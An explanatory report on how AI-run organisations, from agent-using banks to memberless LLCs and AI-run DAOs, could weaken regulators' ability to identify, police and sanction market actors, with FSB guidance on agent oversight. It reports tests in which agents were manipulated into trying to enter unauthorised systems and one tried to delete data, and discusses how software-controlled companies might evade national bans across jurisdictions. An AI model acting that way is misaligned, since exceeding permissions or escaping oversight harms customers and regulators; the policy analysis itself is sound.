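# How autonomous AI-run organisations could affect the regulatory functions that maintain market stability

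## What an AI-run organisation is, and what market regulators do

An AI-run organisation is one in which AI agents make the day-to-day decisions and few or no people direct them. It might be a company with human owners, a legal shell with none, or a program that holds money on a computer network and has no legal existence. Financial regulation developed around firms with people in charge. Authorities license those people, inspect their records, question them when trading looks odd, and fine or ban them when they break the rules. Economists, lawyers and regulators disagree about how much of this would still work on an organisation with nobody in charge and how that would affect market stability, though much of the disagreement concerns organisations that do not exist yet.

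Market stability is the ability of markets to keep pricing, trading and paying through a shock without spreading losses widely. *Driverless Finance* (Allen, 2020) similarly describes financial stability as a state in which institutions and markets work well and withstand shocks, so that they can keep supplying the capital, risk management and payments on which growth depends.

### From agent to organisation

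An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out a series of actions toward a goal with little human direction. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, the economists Hadfield and Koh (2025) borrow an example of the kind of instruction developers have in mind: turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The agent has to work out the rest, including whom to trade with and on what terms. Older trading algorithms follow rules written by a programmer, whereas today's agents get their behaviour from training. Hadfield and Koh warn that "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing", even when the instruction is clear.

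OpenAI's internal scale of AI progress, which Hadfield and Koh cite, puts agents at stage three and organisations at stage five, where an AI system can do the work of an entire organisation. *What if Organizations Ran Themselves?* (Benedict, 2025) calls much the same thing an "AI-enabled autonomous organisation". Benedict, a former chief information officer of Australia's central bank, expects people to found the early ones and thinks AI systems may found later ones. In June 2025, Benedict thought no fully capable version existed yet.

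The different kinds of AI-run organisation depend on a few legal and technical devices. Limited liability means that a company's owners can lose what they put in, but creditors normally cannot claim their other property. A limited liability company (LLC) is a flexible US business form with that protection. Its owners, called members, set its rules in a private contract called the operating agreement. A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers keep together, with no central keeper. Its users can usually act under a string of characters instead of a name. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that carries out a transaction automatically when set conditions are met. A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) is a group that holds assets and makes decisions through such programs, often by a vote of the holders of its digital tokens.

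AI can run an organisation to four degrees:

- A regulated firm uses agents. Benedict names XTX Markets, an algorithmic trading firm, among those using agents that learn by trial and error to forecast markets.
- An agent manages a company that people own. The startup Skyfall AI planned in July 2026 to buy a small online business for up to $1 million and let its AI run much of it, as Gil (2026), in *This Startup Wants to Buy a Company*, reported.
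- A legal entity has no human member. The standard example is the zero-member LLC, whose operating agreement tells it to do what a piece of software decides.
- Software holds assets with no legal entity around it. An AI-run DAO that nobody has registered would be one. Benedict reports that Tether, which issues a digital currency pegged to the dollar, has launched a platform on which AI-assisted DAOs can accumulate digital assets.

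The regulatory problem changes from one degree to the next. A trading firm that uses agents still has a licence, capital and named managers, but those managers may not understand what the agents are doing. Where an agent manages a company for an owner, authorities may well find the owner, but the owner may have made none of the decisions and is protected from the company's debts by limited liability. A memberless LLC has an entry on a public register and possibly a bank account, but no person behind either. Unregistered software may have assets but no name. Organisations can also move between these degrees. Benedict expects some to start with known founders and then develop beyond anything the founders set up. A claim that holds for a licensed trading firm can easily fail for a memberless LLC, so readers need to know which of the four a writer means.

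### The jobs that keep markets stable

The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) sets global standards for securities regulation. Its principles are the benchmark for judging national regimes, according to the Bank for International Settlements' summary, *IOSCO Principles* (2023). IOSCO's *Objectives and Principles of Securities Regulation* (2017) contains 38 principles with three aims: to protect investors, to keep markets fair, efficient and transparent, and to reduce systemic risk, the danger that one failure sets off others. Regulators do seven practical jobs that cover most of what matters for stability.

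| Regulatory function | What authorities do | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Identification and licensing | Decide who may deal, broker or run a market | A name |
| Records and disclosure | Make firms record and report their trades, results and risks | Access to the records |
| Detection of market abuse | Search orders and trades for manipulation and insider dealing | Data, and a theory of what the trader intended |
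| Prudential supervision | Check that a firm has enough capital for the risks it runs | Someone to question |
| Trading halts | Pause a market, or cut off one participant | A point of control |
| Sanctions | Fine, ban or withdraw a licence | Something the offender can lose |
| Orderly winding up | Close a failed firm while containing the losses | Assets within reach and a decision-maker |

In its text, IOSCO assumes that firms have managers and does not mention AI. One principle requires brokers and other intermediaries to have a compliance function "through which management of the intermediary accepts primary responsibility" for proper conduct and risk control.

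States had to build the systems that supply names, even though names seem the easiest item in the table to supply. Hadfield and Koh trace legal surnames to the Qin state of the 4th century BCE, which imposed them to tax people. Today a firm must register with a state before it can sue or answer a suit in that state's courts, which is part of why anyone will sign a contract with it. Hadfield and Koh observe that AI agents have no equivalent system of identity and registration.

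Records and detection already fail at firms that people run, without any AI agent hiding anything. In August 2025 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) fined the broker Sigma £1,087,300 over 924,584 inaccurate transaction reports, according to The Payments Association's *FCA fines brokerage firm for transaction reporting failures*. The FCA said that bad reports weaken its ability to detect and investigate abuse. The trade outlet FIN (2026) reported that automatic surveillance at another firm, Dinosaur Merchant Bank, captured none of the roughly $3.05 billion of trades that clients made between June and October 2024, after a new order system was introduced. The firm noticed the problem in October and took until the following May to fix it.

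Even with perfect data, an investigator has to judge what a trader intended. *Lopez Gonzalez, Sheth, Urra v The FCA* (2025), an Upper Tribunal judgment in a British market manipulation case, quotes an example from an earlier High Court ruling. One seller offers shares at £10, finds no buyer and withdraws the offer, unwilling to take less. Another makes and withdraws the same offer with no wish to sell, only to push the price down. The two look identical from outside, but only the second seller is guilty, because an offer is a false signal only if the person making it does not mean to trade. The authority need not prove a plan to manipulate the market, but it must establish what the order was for. With an AI agent, a court would presumably have to look for that purpose in the agent's instructions and logs, or in the intentions of the people who deployed it.

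One form of trading halt, the circuit breaker, is less demanding. It pauses trading for everyone when prices move too far too fast, and an exchange can apply it without knowing who sent the orders. A kill switch stops a single trader or system, so somebody has to know which one to stop and have a way to reach it.

### One case, from the order to the fine

The Upper Tribunal's judgment also shows how these functions work together when people run the firm. Just before one o'clock on 29 June 2016, two traders at the London firm Mizuho International had four orders to buy Italian government bond futures on Eurex, a derivatives exchange in Frankfurt. Three orders were for 500 contracts and one was for 200. One of the traders also had an order to sell 25. Within seconds the 25 contracts sold, and the traders cancelled all four buy orders. Something very similar happened at half past three. This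 is called spoofing. A large order that the trader does not want filled makes demand look strong, and other participants hurry to take the small order on the opposite side.

The exchange, Eurex, detected the trading. Mizuho International kept records of completed trades in these futures but not of orders, and its monitoring tool could not handle futures. A US affiliate, through which the orders passed, did monitor them but raised no alert. On 26 July Eurex wrote to that affiliate, the registered member of the exchange, and asked it to explain the strategy. The letter reached London on 28 July. Identification worked because the exchange had a member's name, the member knew which firm had sent the orders, and the firm knew which desk they came from.

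The desk produced nine more suspicious episodes on 28 July, the last at around four in the afternoon. Compliance staff then took the step closest to a trading halt by telling the head of the desk, Diego Urra, to stop placing such orders. He told the others, and the pattern ended immediately.

Gathering records and questioning the traders took much longer. The firm reviewed the desk's messages and a sample of its trading, but reached no definite conclusion about manipulation. It gave Urra a final warning and Poojan Sheth, a junior trader, a first warning, and took no action against the third man, Jorge Lopez Gonzalez. The FCA received the review in October 2016 and appointed investigators the following March. It then requested the exchange's data through BaFin, the German regulator, and did not receive the roughly 16.5 million lines until September 2017. In interviews in 2018, Urra and Sheth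 declined to answer questions.

The traders later said that the large orders had been real. Urra and Sheth said they were a way of discovering hidden demand, and Lopez said they were advance cover for client business he expected. The FCA relied on the pattern across 233 occasions in two months, in which virtually none of the large orders filled but 95% of the small ones did, according to Clifford Chance's *Upper Tribunal decision in Urra, Lopez & Sheth v FCA* (2025). The tribunal tested the explanations against their conduct and found all three traders dishonest. Orders that lasted a few seconds gave nobody time to reveal hidden demand, and the traders had no note of the strategy or of anything they had learned from it.

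The last step was sanctions, which the FCA decided on in October 2022. The traders challenged the fines and bans, and in July 2025 the tribunal upheld the bans and set the fines at £223,400, £100,000 and £57,600, as the FCA announced. Lewis Silkin's *Upper Tribunal upholds FCA's market manipulation bans* (2025) dates the final notices to 5 August 2025, nine years after the trades. That is unusually slow. The FCA says cases closed in 2023/24 took 42 months on average, and the Dinosaur case took it nine months. The tribunal found some of the early delay unexplained.

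The case did not involve prudential supervision or winding up. The desk accounted for less than 0.43% of trading in the contract, and the firm's review found no abnormal effect on the market. The case is therefore a test of how authorities police conduct, and it offers little evidence of how they would cope with a crash. Much still depended on people. A manager could pass on an order to stop, a tribunal could disbelieve the traders' stories, and a ban could end careers.

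### Four views, and where they part

Benedict sees AI-run organisations as a threat to regulation itself, because regulators assume that they can identify decision-makers, hold them to the law, and enforce it within a known jurisdiction. An organisation with hidden founders and no headquarters would undermine all three assumptions. Benedict worries most about memberless entities and unregistered software.

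Others argue that the existing duties of regulated firms and their managers are enough, because whoever deploys an agent is responsible for what it does. Hadfield and Koh discuss a broader version, in which every agent that makes contracts would have to be registered to an accountable person or firm. But they note that few legal systems hold people liable for acts they could neither foresee nor prevent.

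A third group would give AI-run organisations their own legal form, as Delaware proposes to test with its "artificial intelligence company". Hadfield and Koh compare the idea to the invention of the corporation. The organisation could then sue and be sued in its own name, but only if it also held assets a court could seize.

Allen is instead concerned about "correlation by algorithm", in which many firms hand their decisions to a few algorithms and so may all buy or sell at the same moment. This could cause the market to break down even if every firm is licensed, solvent and honest.

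These views depend on different answers to four questions: how AI agents behave when they run a business or trade, whether authorities can find and reach a responsible person, whether the prospect of a penalty changes what an AI-run organisation does, and whether supervisors can detect trouble and stop it before losses spread. Benedict's case rests mostly on whether authorities can reach a responsible person. The defence of existing duties depends on that too, and on whether penalties change behaviour. A new legal form is largely an attempt to make penalties effective against organisations that have no owner. Allen's argument would hold even if authorities could reach a responsible person and penalties worked, because it depends on how agents behave together and how fast anyone can intervene.

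## The view that AI-run organisations would defeat regulation

Benedict makes the case with an imagined trading day. One morning an organisation on servers far from Wall Street starts buying and selling shares through a network of AI agents, solely to maximise its return. The agents trade in milliseconds, as existing algorithms do, but they also look for new markets and buy controlling interests in companies. By noon the organisation has large stakes in a dozen firms and is using its inside knowledge to front-run, or trade ahead of orders it knows are coming. A blockchain hides its human owners, and the authorities cannot find anyone to hold accountable. By the time the authorities try to intervene, people have begun to doubt that regulators can stabilise the market.

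In Benedict's scenario, the threat to stability is that investors lose confidence when they see someone break the rules openly and the regulator fail to respond. The scenario does not include a crash, and Benedict does not say how losses would spread from one firm to another.

### What fails with each assumption

Regulators assume that they can identify whoever makes the decisions, but Benedict thinks some AI-run organisations could operate entirely under pseudonyms. This would weaken licensing, because refusing a licence to an unidentified applicant does little about an organisation that trades without a licence or through somebody else's account. Prudential supervision would fail too, because nobody would be there to answer questions about capital. Circuit breakers would work as before, and detection would still work in part. An exchange would see a strange pattern of orders, though it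 might not realise that five accounts belonged to one trader, and it could not ask what the orders were for.

Winding up a failed organisation also depends on being able to identify owners, since somebody has to establish what belonged to it. Fagan (2026) argues in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* that property rights have historically rested on traceability, and that AI systems that can copy and govern themselves and earn money complicate this.

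Regulators also assume that they can hold decision-makers accountable and compel them to comply. Benedict expects layers of code, smart contracts and agents to shield even people regulators can identify from liability, and in some cases to leave no person or legal entity to penalise. Sanctions would then be less effective, and record-keeping would weaken too, because firms keep records partly to avoid fines. A similar concern arises in the debate over giving AI systems legal personhood. The Institute for Family Studies (2026), a US think tank, warned in a policy brief that personhood could shield AI companies from liability for the harm their systems cause.

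The remaining assumption is that enforcement happens within a defined jurisdiction. Software can run on servers in several countries and move between them, so a court in one country may have nothing there to enforce its order against. This affects any task that requires compulsion, such as obtaining records, seizing assets and winding up a failed firm. Borders slow regulators down even when people run the firm. In the Mizuho case, the FCA waited months for trading data from Germany.

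Benedict says little about how an organisation with nobody in charge could own shares or sign a contract, a question legal scholars had been debating for a decade.

### A company with no owner

In *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, the law professor Bayern (2014) began with the problem of how software could send and receive payments. Bank accounts belong to people or legal entities, and banks have to check who their customers are. Bitcoin, a digital currency on a blockchain, lets any program with an internet connection receive and send money without a bank. Bayern imagined a program that stores backups of customers' data, charges them in bitcoin and pays for its own computing. Software could also run a network of vending machines this way, paying people to install and fill them.

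Such a program could do business without any legal status. If it wanted to own a building, open a bank account or sue a supplier, it would need the law to recognise it as somebody. An LLC can supply that recognition. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, gives the method in four steps:

1. A founder registers an LLC with a state and becomes its only member.
2. The founder has the LLC adopt an operating agreement under which it will do whatever a particular piece of software decides.
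3. The founder transfers to the LLC the equipment the software runs on and any intellectual property in it.
4. The founder leaves, so the LLC has no members.

The company is already a legal person, and the software never becomes one. The company's operating agreement gives the software's output legal effect, much as an agreement can set owners' payments by a formula that only a computer works out. The software can be simple. Bayern suggests that a basic program that brokers online storage would be enough.

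The fourth step is the difficult one, because more than twenty states base their LLC laws on a model statute, the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, under which an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern's way round this is to override the rule in the LLC's operating agreement. The act lists the mandatory rules, which an agreement cannot change. Its other rules are defaults, which apply only if the agreement does not replace them. The list includes some of the grounds on which a court can dissolve an LLC, but not the 90-day rule, so a founder could write an agreement under which the company continues indefinitely without members. Bayern acknowledged in 2014 that the omission might be an oversight.

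New York's statute seems to offer a more direct route. Bayern points out in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* that the statute lets an LLC exist without members for 180 days "or such other period" as the operating agreement provides.

### Would a court accept it?

The main critic is Scherer (2018), in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues*. According to Bayern, Scherer starts from the wording of the statutes. New York's defines an LLC as an organisation "of one or more persons", and LLC laws generally assume that members or managers run the company. Scherer concludes that an LLC with no members stops being an LLC. The broader objection behind this is that courts would refuse to read a business statute in a way that produced such an absurd result.

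Bayern replies that definitions in a statute are not rules about when a company must end. New York's definition applies "unless the context otherwise requires", and another section of the law provides for LLCs that have lost their last member. Virginia lets an LLC begin with no members and sets no default time limit. The model act also permits "shelf" companies, which people register in advance to sell later.

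These examples show that legislators have thought about memberless companies. They are weaker evidence that legislators would accept a company meant never to have an owner again, and Bayern concedes that a shelf company differs from an autonomous one.

Bayern responds to the objection about absurdity by asking how the question would ever reach a judge. Suppose a robot-controlled LLC buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbours find out and sue. They have lost nothing, and it is hard to say what the court should undo. Even if the judge declared the LLC dissolved, it would continue to exist while someone wound up its affairs, which can take years. This seems a good answer to offended neighbours, but it is less persuasive against a market regulator with evidence of manipulation, which would have a real grievance and a public duty to act on it.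 Bayern agrees that the state could regulate, sue or dissolve a memberless LLC like any other.

In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), UCLA law professor LoPucki also doubts that the statutes allow a company with no members, but thinks this hardly matters because Bayern offers an alternative. The founder creates two LLCs, makes each the only member of the other, and then leaves both. Each company still has a member, as the statutes require, without any human being a member of either.

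Another substitute keeps human members but makes them powerless. Bayern imagines an LLC with 1,000 members, chosen more or less at random and paid a small sum to join. Any new decision needs the agreement of 990 members, and the founder pays 20 members to vote against everything. That leaves at most 980 votes in favour, so nothing can change and the software stays in control. A dishonest founder could much more simply invent a member. Operating agreements are private, so an outsider would first have to suspect the arrangement and then prove it.

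Neither Bayern nor LoPucki cites a court decision on an ownerless company under software control. The legal argument is therefore untested, but a ruling against one way of setting up such a company might have little effect, because there are many other ways to reach nearly the same result.

### Why such companies might do best in crime

Bayern considers the step to full autonomy a small one, since software with one cooperative human behind it can already do almost everything a memberless LLC could. LoPucki replies that the human matters because almost any human controller would refuse to do some things, and would fear prison or the disapproval of friends and family. A company controlled by software risks only the resources it spends on a plan. Registering another company can also cost as little as $70, and the same software can then control both, whereas a criminal who wants a second trustworthy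 accomplice must find one.

LoPucki expects software to have its biggest advantage in unlawful business, where the threat of punishment restrains human competitors most. Software might also have advantages in lawful business, such as speed and the ability to keep knowledge that other firms lose when staff leave.

The company is essential to this argument. Ransomware can collect bitcoin without any legal status, but it cannot lease an office, open a bank account or sign a contract with a legitimate business. It could steal or invent a human identity, but it would constantly risk discovery. A company gives it a legal identity that is familiar to everyone it deals with.

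LoPucki also lists reasons why someone might set up such a company and give up control of it. One is that the company could still benefit its founder, for example by manipulating securities prices. Another is to avoid liability. A founder who told the software only to maximise returns may have lacked the intent that prosecutors must prove if the software later commits a crime. Bayern is less pessimistic about civil claims, because limited liability does not excuse people from their own negligence. Releasing a dangerous system could well be negligent, but a claimant would still have to find the designer.

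The claim about crime is a prediction based on incentives, and LoPucki ran no tests on software. The assumption that software would be ruthless unless someone programmed it otherwise needs evidence about how AI agents behave.

Lawyers often assume that a corporation, unlike an LLC, must have a board of human directors. *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?*, a law review article, holds that corporate managers must be natural persons, although other kinds of firm may have legal persons as managers. LoPucki tested the assumption with the company registry by registering a Delaware company called BA 230 Corporation, whose founding document said that it would have no board and that an LLC would manage it. Delaware granted the charter, later accepted a tax report that named no director, and still listed the company as in good standing in August 2017. The registry may not have looked closely, and its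 acceptance is not a court ruling. But that acceptance may be all someone needs at first to start trading under a company name.

### Why one government's ban might fail

LoPucki argues that a law forbidding software to control companies would accomplish little, because a company can register in one place and operate in another, almost anywhere in the world. The law of the place where it registered still governs its internal structure, a rule American lawyers call the internal affairs doctrine. A founder can therefore avoid one state's ban by registering in another state, and still do business in the first.

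Governments also have a financial reason not to pass the ban. Company registrations supplied more than a quarter of Delaware's revenue in 2005. Buyers tend to prefer fewer restrictions and less disclosure, so a state that adds restrictions loses customers to its rivals, while the companies it meant to restrict continue to operate elsewhere.

LoPucki checked how far this holds outside the United States by examining the law in Britain, Germany, Switzerland, the Cayman Islands, Japan, India, China and a free-trade zone in the United Arab Emirates. None allows a company with no members, but all eight allow another company to be the controlling member, which makes chains and circles of ownership possible. Most require at least one human director or representative, but a founder can often hire one who will follow instructions. Some of these "nominee" directors have each held more than 4,000 directorships.

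An existing company can also leave before a ban takes effect by merging into a foreign company, converting into one or selling all its assets to one. Six of the eight jurisdictions permit at least one such move in each direction, while Japan and China permit none.

An AI-run company could also defend itself by keeping copies in several jurisdictions. LoPucki imagines ten jurisdictions that are each 90% likely to adopt a ban. If a company had a copy in each, one copy would survive on average. But the chance that at least one survived would be only about 65% if the ten decisions were independent, and lower if governments tended to follow each other.

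American states have moved in different directions. Reyes (2021), in *Autonomous Corporate Personhood*, reports that several changed their company law to accommodate businesses that run entirely on computer code. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* examines laws that Idaho and Utah have passed against AI personhood. On LoPucki's reasoning, a founder in Utah would register somewhere else. Such laws also might not apply to Bayern's method, in which the legal person is an ordinary company.

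The argument is strongest for company law, and market regulators have other powers. LoPucki acknowledges that a government can seize a foreign company's assets on its territory and set conditions for doing business there. Governments have rarely used these powers to police who controls a foreign company, but presumably they could if ownerless companies began to do serious harm.

### How much of the route is open today

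Benedict's trading day runs together steps that differ a good deal in how plausible they are.

| Step | What it relies on | How well established |
|---|---|---|
| Have a company do what software decides | Ordinary company law | Little disputed |
| Leave the company with no human owner | Ordinary company law | Disputed, but with several substitutes |
| Hide the founders | Shell companies and hired directors, or a blockchain | Researchers formed anonymous companies before 2018 |
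| Receive and spend money without a bank | A blockchain | Possible since Bitcoin |
| Control a listed US company without revealing that software is in charge | False disclosures | Possible only through securities fraud, according to LoPucki |
| Stay in business, handle lawsuits and move ahead of a ban | Very capable AI agents | No example in any of these works |

Blockchain anonymity matters less than the trading story suggests, and Benedict says an autonomous organisation can do without it. Shell companies, which exist on paper and do no business of their own, have long hidden the people behind them. LoPucki describes a study in which J.C. Sharman and colleagues sent 7,462 requests for anonymous companies to 3,773 company-registration firms in 181 countries. Almost half of the firms did not ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for no identity documents at all. In an earlier test,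 Sharman obtained a Nevada company with an online account at one of the five largest US banks. The bank asked only for a scan of a driving licence, which had an out-of-date address but still gave an investigator a name to start from. These results predate 2018, and the rules on disclosing owners have since changed.

Only software that holds money without a company needs blockchain anonymity. That software has trouble entering the markets that regulators most want to protect, because people buy listed shares through brokers and exchanges that are identifiable, licensed and required to check their customers. To trade there, the software needs a company or a human go-between, and the authorities can start their enquiries with either. LoPucki makes a similar point about crime, arguing that without companies, algorithms would be stuck in the underworld, unable to make much use of their wealth.

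Benedict's organisation would also have trouble hiding large stakes. Anyone who controls more than 5% of a listed US company's shares has to disclose their identity and voting power. LoPucki concludes that an owner with no human beings behind it would arouse suspicion and probably an investigation, and that naming false owners would be fraud. The disclosure rule would not rule out the trading day, because filings are due days after a purchase and the scheme was over by noon. But it would make long-term secret control of a dozen public companies much harder than the story implies.

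An organisation also needs a lot of money, its own or borrowed, to disturb a large market. A court can freeze or seize money in a brokerage account, unlike bitcoin whose keys nobody can find. A memberless LLC with almost no assets could cheat its customers and leave nobody to punish, but it would struggle to threaten market stability unless it found a willing lender or there were many like it.

The least certain steps in the argument depend on what the software can do. It would have to earn money, notice that a ban was coming, register abroad, and hire directors who kept quiet. In 2014 Bayern thought that AI probably would not know how to respond to a lawsuit, and suggested that it could hire a lawyer. AI agents have improved a great deal since then, so this part could change fastest. The people it hires may remain a weak point for longer. LoPucki notes that, according to investigators, the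 front men of criminal companies usually confess when the police confront them.

The best-supported version of the view is that existing law probably lets someone set up a company that does ordinary business with a valid name, few assets and nobody in charge. The stronger claim, that such organisations would defeat regulation altogether, is true only if their software can outmanoeuvre several governments at once while keeping access to their markets.

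### What these authors would do about it

Benedict wants rules that do not assume a human is making the decisions:

- Any AI-run organisation that holds assets or trades would keep records that the public can audit.
- Regulators would have a kill switch for organisations whose transactions threaten to destabilise markets.
- Regulators would test controls in sandboxes, which are supervised trials, before organisations operate freely. One idea to test is building legal compliance into smart contracts or into the AI models.
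- AI systems would monitor these organisations in real time and alert regulators to unusual behaviour.
- Countries would agree on common standards and recognise each other's enforcement decisions.

Bayern proposes that a state let memberless LLCs exist indefinitely if each pays an annual fee, provides a digital address for legal papers and satisfies court judgments against it. To encourage designers to use the LLC form, the law could hold the company, rather than the designer, liable for harm that the software causes. Where software operates without a company, courts could allow people to sue it directly and could order the seizure of the cryptographic keys that control its money.

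LoPucki calls for four legal changes:

- Governments would regulate advanced AI directly, by requiring certain features in its programming and checking that developers had installed them.
- The law would prohibit algorithms from controlling companies.
- Every company would have to reveal its beneficial owners, the human beings who ultimately own or control it.
- Governments would automate their cooperation so that they could trace international payments in real time, which would mean amending treaties.

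LoPucki doubts that governments will make these changes in time and thinks that effective reform would require them to stop competing to sell company registrations.

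## The view that duties on regulated firms and their managers are enough

The organisation in Benedict's story needs a broker to buy its shares. Defenders of the existing rules argue that if a licensed firm like this broker is responsible for every order it accepts, regulators can act even when they do not know who or what is behind one. The same reasoning applies to a bank that hands its own decisions to an agent, because the bank still holds the licence.

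Many financial authorities take roughly this position. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of national authorities and international standard-setters. In its draft guidance, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (June 2026), the FSB said that it and the standard-setters favour "technology-neutral" approaches, which place the same duty on a firm whatever tools it uses.

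FINRA, the industry body that polices US brokers, told its members much the same in Regulatory Notice 24-09 in June 2024. Its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other tool. Rule 3110, for example, requires each firm to put a qualified supervisor in charge of each line of business. FINRA's 2026 oversight report warned that AI agents may act without anyone's approval or go beyond what the user intended. It suggested that firms track what their agents do and decide where a person should step in, but it created no new rule.

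### Why a rule need not mention AI

If a bank's trading agent behaved like the traders at Mizuho International, an authority would have to establish the purpose of the agent's orders to prove spoofing. To enforce a duty to have adequate controls, it would only have to show that the bank let the system trade without proper testing or failed to monitor its orders. The FCA's cases against Sigma and Dinosaur Merchant Bank were about faulty reports and faulty surveillance, so they did not depend on anyone's intentions.

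General duties may therefore be easier to enforce against a firm that uses AI than bans on particular kinds of trading. They also continue to apply as technology changes. A rule written in 2020 about machine learning models might not have covered the agents of 2026, whereas a duty on firms to control their trading systems covers both.

Brokers must check who their customers are and apply limits to the orders those customers send through them. A broker could lose its licence if it let a memberless LLC's software disrupt a market, so brokers have a reason to turn away customers they do not understand.

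### A name for every job

Britain attaches many of these duties to individuals through the Senior Managers and Certification Regime. Parliament legislated for it in 2013, after the authorities had struggled to hold bank executives personally responsible for their part in the financial crisis. The regime has covered banks since 2016 and most other financial firms since 2019.

A firm needs regulators' approval before anyone takes one of its top jobs, such as chief executive, chief risk officer or head of operations and technology. Each of these senior managers has a written statement of responsibilities, so the regulator can look up who was responsible when something goes wrong. The firm itself must certify each year that a larger group of staff are fit for their jobs, including anyone who approves the deployment of a trading algorithm. In 2025 the government proposed replacing the certification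 requirement with lighter rules.

When a firm breaks a rule, the regulator can act against the senior manager responsible for that part of the business, but it must prove that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or stop the breach. It can then fine the manager, with no upper limit, and ban them from the industry. A reckless decision that causes a bank to fail is a crime, with a maximum sentence of seven years in prison.

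A case about a bank's computer system suggests how this might work for AI. In April 2018 TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new platform, which a supplier had built and ran, and many customers could not bank properly. Five years later the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. It said he had not obtained enough assurance that the supplier was ready.

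A manager whose firm rents an agent from an AI company would be in a similar position, and the supplier might also change the underlying model without adequate notice, as the FSB warns. A manager who tested an agent in March could then be responsible in June for one that behaves differently.

The reasonable steps test also limits managers' personal responsibility. Suppose a manager tests an agent thoroughly, restricts what it can do and monitors it, and it still breaks the rules in a way nobody foresaw. The firm may be liable, but the manager has a good defence. Hadfield and Koh's doubt about holding people liable for what they could neither foresee nor prevent therefore applies even inside a regulated bank. A manager's liability depends heavily on which steps count as reasonable when an agent makes the decision, and the legislation does not specify them.

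### What the Financial Stability Board advises

The FSB's guidance is the fullest international attempt so far to describe those steps for financial firms. The June draft sets out 12 practices, four for the whole firm and eight for particular uses of AI. The last two deal with security and suppliers.

| Area | Practice | What the firm should do |
|---|---|---|
| Whole firm | 1. Strategic direction | Have the board fit AI to the firm's strategy and to the risks it will accept |
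| Whole firm | 2. Accountability | Define who is responsible for what, and keep testing and audit independent of the developers |
| Whole firm | 3. Risk management | Identify and document its uses of AI and bring their risks into its existing controls |
| Whole firm | 4. Adaptability | Update skills and controls as the technology changes |
| Each use | 5. Risk assessment | Judge how much a use matters and what could go wrong, at the start and afterwards |
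| Each use | 6. Selection | Choose a model that suits the task and its risks |
| Each use | 7. Data | Keep data accurate, complete and secure |
| Each use | 8. Explainability | Prefer AI whose outputs staff can explain, or add other controls |
| Each use | 9. Performance | Test before launch and monitor afterwards |
| Each use | 10. Human oversight | Match supervision to the risk and to how independently the AI acts |
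| Security | 11. Cyber risk | Include attacks that use or target AI in tests and exercises |
| Suppliers | 12. Third parties | Manage dependence on outside AI providers, including what happens if one fails |

Most of this is ordinary risk management with AI added. The parts most relevant to AI-run organisations are under the first and tenth practices. A board could, for example, prohibit fully automated decisions in critical areas of the business. A bank that did so could not become AI-run in the areas where failure would matter most.

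The draft describes several arrangements for human oversight. With a human "in the loop", a person approves every decision, which suits work such as health insurance claims, where accuracy matters more than speed. A human "on the loop" steps in only when necessary. A human "in command" sets the limits and decides how much freedom the AI has, without reviewing each decision. The FSB intends this last arrangement for highly autonomous systems such as agents. Firms can also have a kill switch, which may shut a system down completely or gradually return control to people.

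The advice on agents is more concrete. Firms could give each agent its own identifier and only the permissions its task requires. They could require human approval for payments above a set value and prevent agents from operating payment systems directly. They could also log an agent's reasoning at each decision, the tools and data it used, and how it defined success. Such a log would give an investigator something like the messages and notes that the tribunal looked for in the Mizuho case, although an agent's stated reasoning may not reveal what drove its decision.

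The FSB also explains why oversight might fail. One agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps and make a mistake at any of them. As firms use more agents, people cannot realistically watch them in real time, and staff may not notice a problem soon enough to intervene. In its draft, the FSB suggests that AI could do some of the monitoring, but says firms and individuals would still "retain ultimate accountability".

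A head of trading does not watch every trade but is still responsible for the limits, the staff and the alarms. Managers can be responsible for AI agents in the same way, even if they cannot see everything the agents do, as long as the limits actually constrain the agents. In a life insurer's tests, people could manipulate agents into trying to enter systems they had no permission to use, and one agent tried to delete data files, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026). The tests revealed these problems before customers were involved. They also suggest that telling an agent what it may do is a weak control unless the firm's systems block everything else.

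The FSB says a firm may decide not to use an agent if the supplier will not provide enough information about its model and no other control makes up for that.

### What changed in the final text

The FSB published the final version on 15 October 2026. It kept the 12 practices and, as DIGIT reports, added material on agents, documentation, transparency and suppliers. The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), a Reuters story, describes the main changes on agents. The FSB now advises firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask a person for approval, and to supervise higher-risk uses more intensively. It attributed the tougher advice to comments on the draft, growing interest among financial firms, and the distinct risks of agents.

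The draft had already suggested human approval for high-risk actions, so the triggers appear to be a firmer version of that idea. They are a compromise between checking nothing and checking everything, which would remove most of the benefit of having an agent. How well they work depends largely on how a firm writes them. If the trigger is £10,000 per payment, for example, an agent could send a hundred payments of £9,000 without human approval, so the firm would also need a limit on the total.

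The other change concerns the draft's advice that firms, as agents became more common, should adapt their staff controls and treat agents as "synthetic employees". The idea had some appeal because banks know how to give a new recruit limited authority and take it away. JPMorgan Chase objected in its response to the draft. It accepted that some controls might resemble those for employees, but wanted firms to focus on tracing each action to whoever or whatever had approved, configured or supervised the agent.

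The FSB removed the advice. In the final text, it instead tells firms to recognise that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways, The Express Tribune reports. This change seems right. Many controls on staff work because employees want to keep their bonuses and careers and stay out of prison, and a firm cannot assume that an agent has any such motive. Comparing agents to employees might also have encouraged managers to blame the agent when something went wrong.

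None of the guidance is binding. The FSB cannot create legal obligations, and its practices are voluntary, so firms can adapt them to their size and risks. The law firm Orrick (2026) notes that the FSB did not design the draft practices for the risks of frontier AI models, the most capable systems available, though some of the practices would help.

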